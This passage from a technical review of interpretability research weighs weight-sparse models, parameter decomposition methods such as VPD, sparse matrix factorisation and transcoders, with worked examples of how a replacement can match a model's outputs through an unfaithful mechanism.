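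They scored each program by restoring the removed weight only where the program predicted it would matter, and separately by restoring it everywhere else. Suppose a program predicts that a weight matters at numbers, and removing that weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. If restoring it only at numbers lowers the loss to 2.0001, the program recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere except at numbers lowers the loss only to 2.0009, those other positions account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 10%, which is 90%. A weight counts as interpretable if its best program scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of the text.

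The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column is the strictest because a weight must have a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text to pass.

| Model | Text used to write the programs | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
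| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and data. On the text used to write the programs, the sparse model's rate is less than twice the dense model's, but on the strictest test it is more than six times as high. A study that skipped the new samples would have greatly overestimated how interpretable dense weights are. The abstract gives a range of 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns.

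The results support the claim that sparse training makes some weights easier to explain, but the explanations describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Using a different language model to write the programs changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the four models stayed in the same order. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most parameters in sparse models have explanations, but they count the zero weights, which would be just as easy to explain if the remaining weights were random.

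### Sparsity depends on the units

The second approach keeps the dense network and changes the units that describe it. The same matrix can be sparse in one set of coordinates and dense in another. For example, take a diagonal matrix that triples the first input and leaves the second unchanged. Rotating the coordinates of both its inputs and its outputs by 45 degrees gives

R · diag(3, 1) · Rᵀ = [2, 1; 1, 2]

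where R is the rotation and the semicolon separates the two rows. The first matrix has two connections and the second has four, but they describe the same map. It still triples one direction, which is now (1, 1), and leaves (1, −1) unchanged.

In a large matrix, the choice of coordinates can greatly change how many connections are needed. Suppose a diagonal matrix has 4,096 rows, with half of its diagonal entries equal to 1 and half equal to −1. After a random rotation, essentially all of its 16.8 million entries are nonzero, with a typical size of 1/64 and an approximately Gaussian distribution. Deleting even the smallest 90% of these entries would remove about 56% of the squared norm, whereas in the original coordinates every entry off the diagonal, 99.98% of the total, could be deleted without changing the matrix. A matrix that appears to have many weak connections may therefore have only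 a few connections in other coordinates.

Changing the units that a matrix connects makes it too easy to claim that the matrix is sparse. The singular value decomposition makes any matrix diagonal, but each new unit usually reads from every input and writes to every output, and a fair count has to include those connections. Changing units is also harder when the network has a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which acts on each original unit separately. In a weight-sparse model, the zeros also single out particular coordinates, because most rotations would turn them into nonzero weights.

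### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of simpler components, aiming for only a few to matter for any one input. Braun and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which uses gradients to estimate which components matter and trains those few to reproduce the output. But gradients can miss components whose effects saturate or cancel, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) developed stochastic parameter decomposition, which tests components by removing random amounts of them.

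A later version, VPD, replaces the random removals with adversarial ones. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) gives the form of its decomposition:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each component reads the input along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. The components and the remainder Δ sum exactly to the original matrix. There are more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent mechanisms in superposition. A separate function assigns each component an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. VPD is designed to make few components important at a time, but each component's two vectors can still be dense.

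To check fidelity, the method scales components down and compares the output with the original model's. The stochastic version multiplies each component by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 always stays whole, while one with g = 0 can take any value from absent to fully present. If two components contribute +5 and −5 and both have g = 0, removing them together would change nothing, but most random choices of m would expose the mistake. VPD instead searches for the values that change the output most.

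*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applied VPD to a language model with 67 million parameters and searched for combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal would damage the output. After about 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2. The model could therefore lose many such combinations without much harm, but the longer search found some that ruined the output, which limits the fidelity claims.

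It is also unclear whether VPD works on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* claims that VPD's components become uninterpretable in larger models and are poor targets for editing, but that paper proposes a competing method.

### Factoring a matrix into sparse parts

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, make the new units' own connections sparse. They approximate a matrix as a product of two others:

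W ≈ AB

Each column of A determines which inputs one unit reads, and the matching row of B determines which outputs that unit writes to. The method minimises the error in the matrix's output on a small sample of text while limiting the total number of nonzero entries in A and B.

Yan and colleagues first replaced a single matrix in GPT-2 small and measured the increase in the model's loss on new text. A few thousand tokens were enough for a close replacement, compared with about a million for transcoders. They then ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task. They tested whether the top units were sufficient for the task by replacing all the others with their average activations, and whether they were necessary by replacing only the top units. When the replacements had losses within 0.001 nats of each other, sparse factors needed far fewer edges than transcoders or a variant of VPD.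 The comparison left out the original VPD because its replacement was not accurate enough.

As with weight-sparse models, part of this advantage comes from counting edges. The matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so a unit with dense vectors has 3,840 edges. If 768 sparse units together have half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, each has about 1,536 edges. A sparse circuit with twice as many units would still have fewer edges. Edge counting also affects the comparison with two controls, which needed more edges than the sparse factors. These controls split the matrix exactly into units with dense vectors, using singular vectors or random rotations. Yan and colleagues also report that their circuits needed fewer units than those of transcoders and VPD, which is stronger evidence that the units suit the tasks.

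Fitting the factors to the weights alone, without any text, gave a relative error of 0.366 in the weights at 75% sparsity, compared with 0.415 when text was used. Yet the version fitted to text predicted text better, because its errors were in directions that the model rarely uses. A close match to the stored weights is therefore an unreliable sign that a replacement behaves like the original.

Errors accumulated when sparse factors replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small. The loss was 3.90 nats, and retraining the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but used about 140 times as many tokens as the retraining. That comparison doesn't count the text used to train GPT-2 itself. After retraining, the factors no longer directly describe the original weights, so a similar loss doesn't guarantee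 that the retrained model works the same way as the original.

### Transcoders with few connections

Each feature in an ordinary transcoder can have weak virtual weights to nearly all the others. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, also by Drori, describes an early attempt to limit these connections. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one. Drori trained each feature to depend on only a few earlier features.

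Drori checked the transcoder's fidelity by measuring how accurately it reconstructs the original model's activations. The error fell as Drori allowed more connections, and many of the features and connections seemed interpretable. To save memory, one version first uses an ordinary, densely connected transcoder to select the features that could be active, then calculates their sparse connections. The sparse connections don't fully explain why a feature is active, because the dense ones have already ruled out some features.

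### The same outputs from a different mechanism

A replacement can match every layer's output and still misrepresent how the model works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a model of logical operations whose true circuit is known. The transcoder turned a multi-step computation into a sum of single-step ones, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this.

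A small invented case shows why. Suppose a model's first layer computes u, which is 1 when inputs a and b are both 1. Its second layer computes v, which is 1 when u and a third input c are both 1. A faithful transcoder needs two active features when all three inputs are 1, one for each step. But a cross-layer transcoder could use these two features, both in the first layer:

- ReLU(a + b + c − 2), which writes both u and v
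- ReLU(a + b − c − 1), which writes only u

For inputs of 0 or 1, these features always give the correct u and v, and at most one is active at a time. A penalty on active features therefore favours the wrong circuit. Suppressing u in the original model also removes v, but suppressing u in the transcoder leaves v in place, because v no longer depends on u there. This shortcut isn't possible in a transcoder whose features write only to their own layer.

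The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes led to very different explanations of the same behaviour. In an online discussion of the result, a commenter reported trying one proposed remedy, a different sparsity penalty, on a Qwen 3 model and seeing little change in how active features were spread across layers.

Even a transcoder for a single layer can learn the wrong mechanism. In Olah (2025), *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, the original network computes the absolute value of each input separately, and a transcoder normally learns the same method. But when 5% of the training examples were the same point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder learned an extra feature, absent from the original network, that detected this point and produced the whole answer. The feature appeared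 because one active feature is sparser than three, and more repetition or a stronger sparsity penalty made it more likely.

In a simplified version, the transcoder's extra feature outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) in each of the first three positions, and its ordinary features stay off near the repeated point. At (1, 1, 1), the transcoder's output is correct. At (1, 1, 0.9), the original network gives (1, 1, 0.9), but the transcoder gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Lowering one input changes all three of the transcoder's outputs, so the transcoder has connections between inputs and outputs that the original network doesn't have.

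The Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output changes with each input, captures this difference. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, J and J′. Computing them in full would take too much computation, so the penalty uses random vectors v:

E‖Jv − J′v‖²

If the vectors are suitably scaled, this equals the sum of the squared differences between all the entries. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, but the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as very preliminary and doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian perfectly in real models, because their Jacobians probably include many small effects of superposition. A perfect match would reproduce this interference as well as the mechanism.
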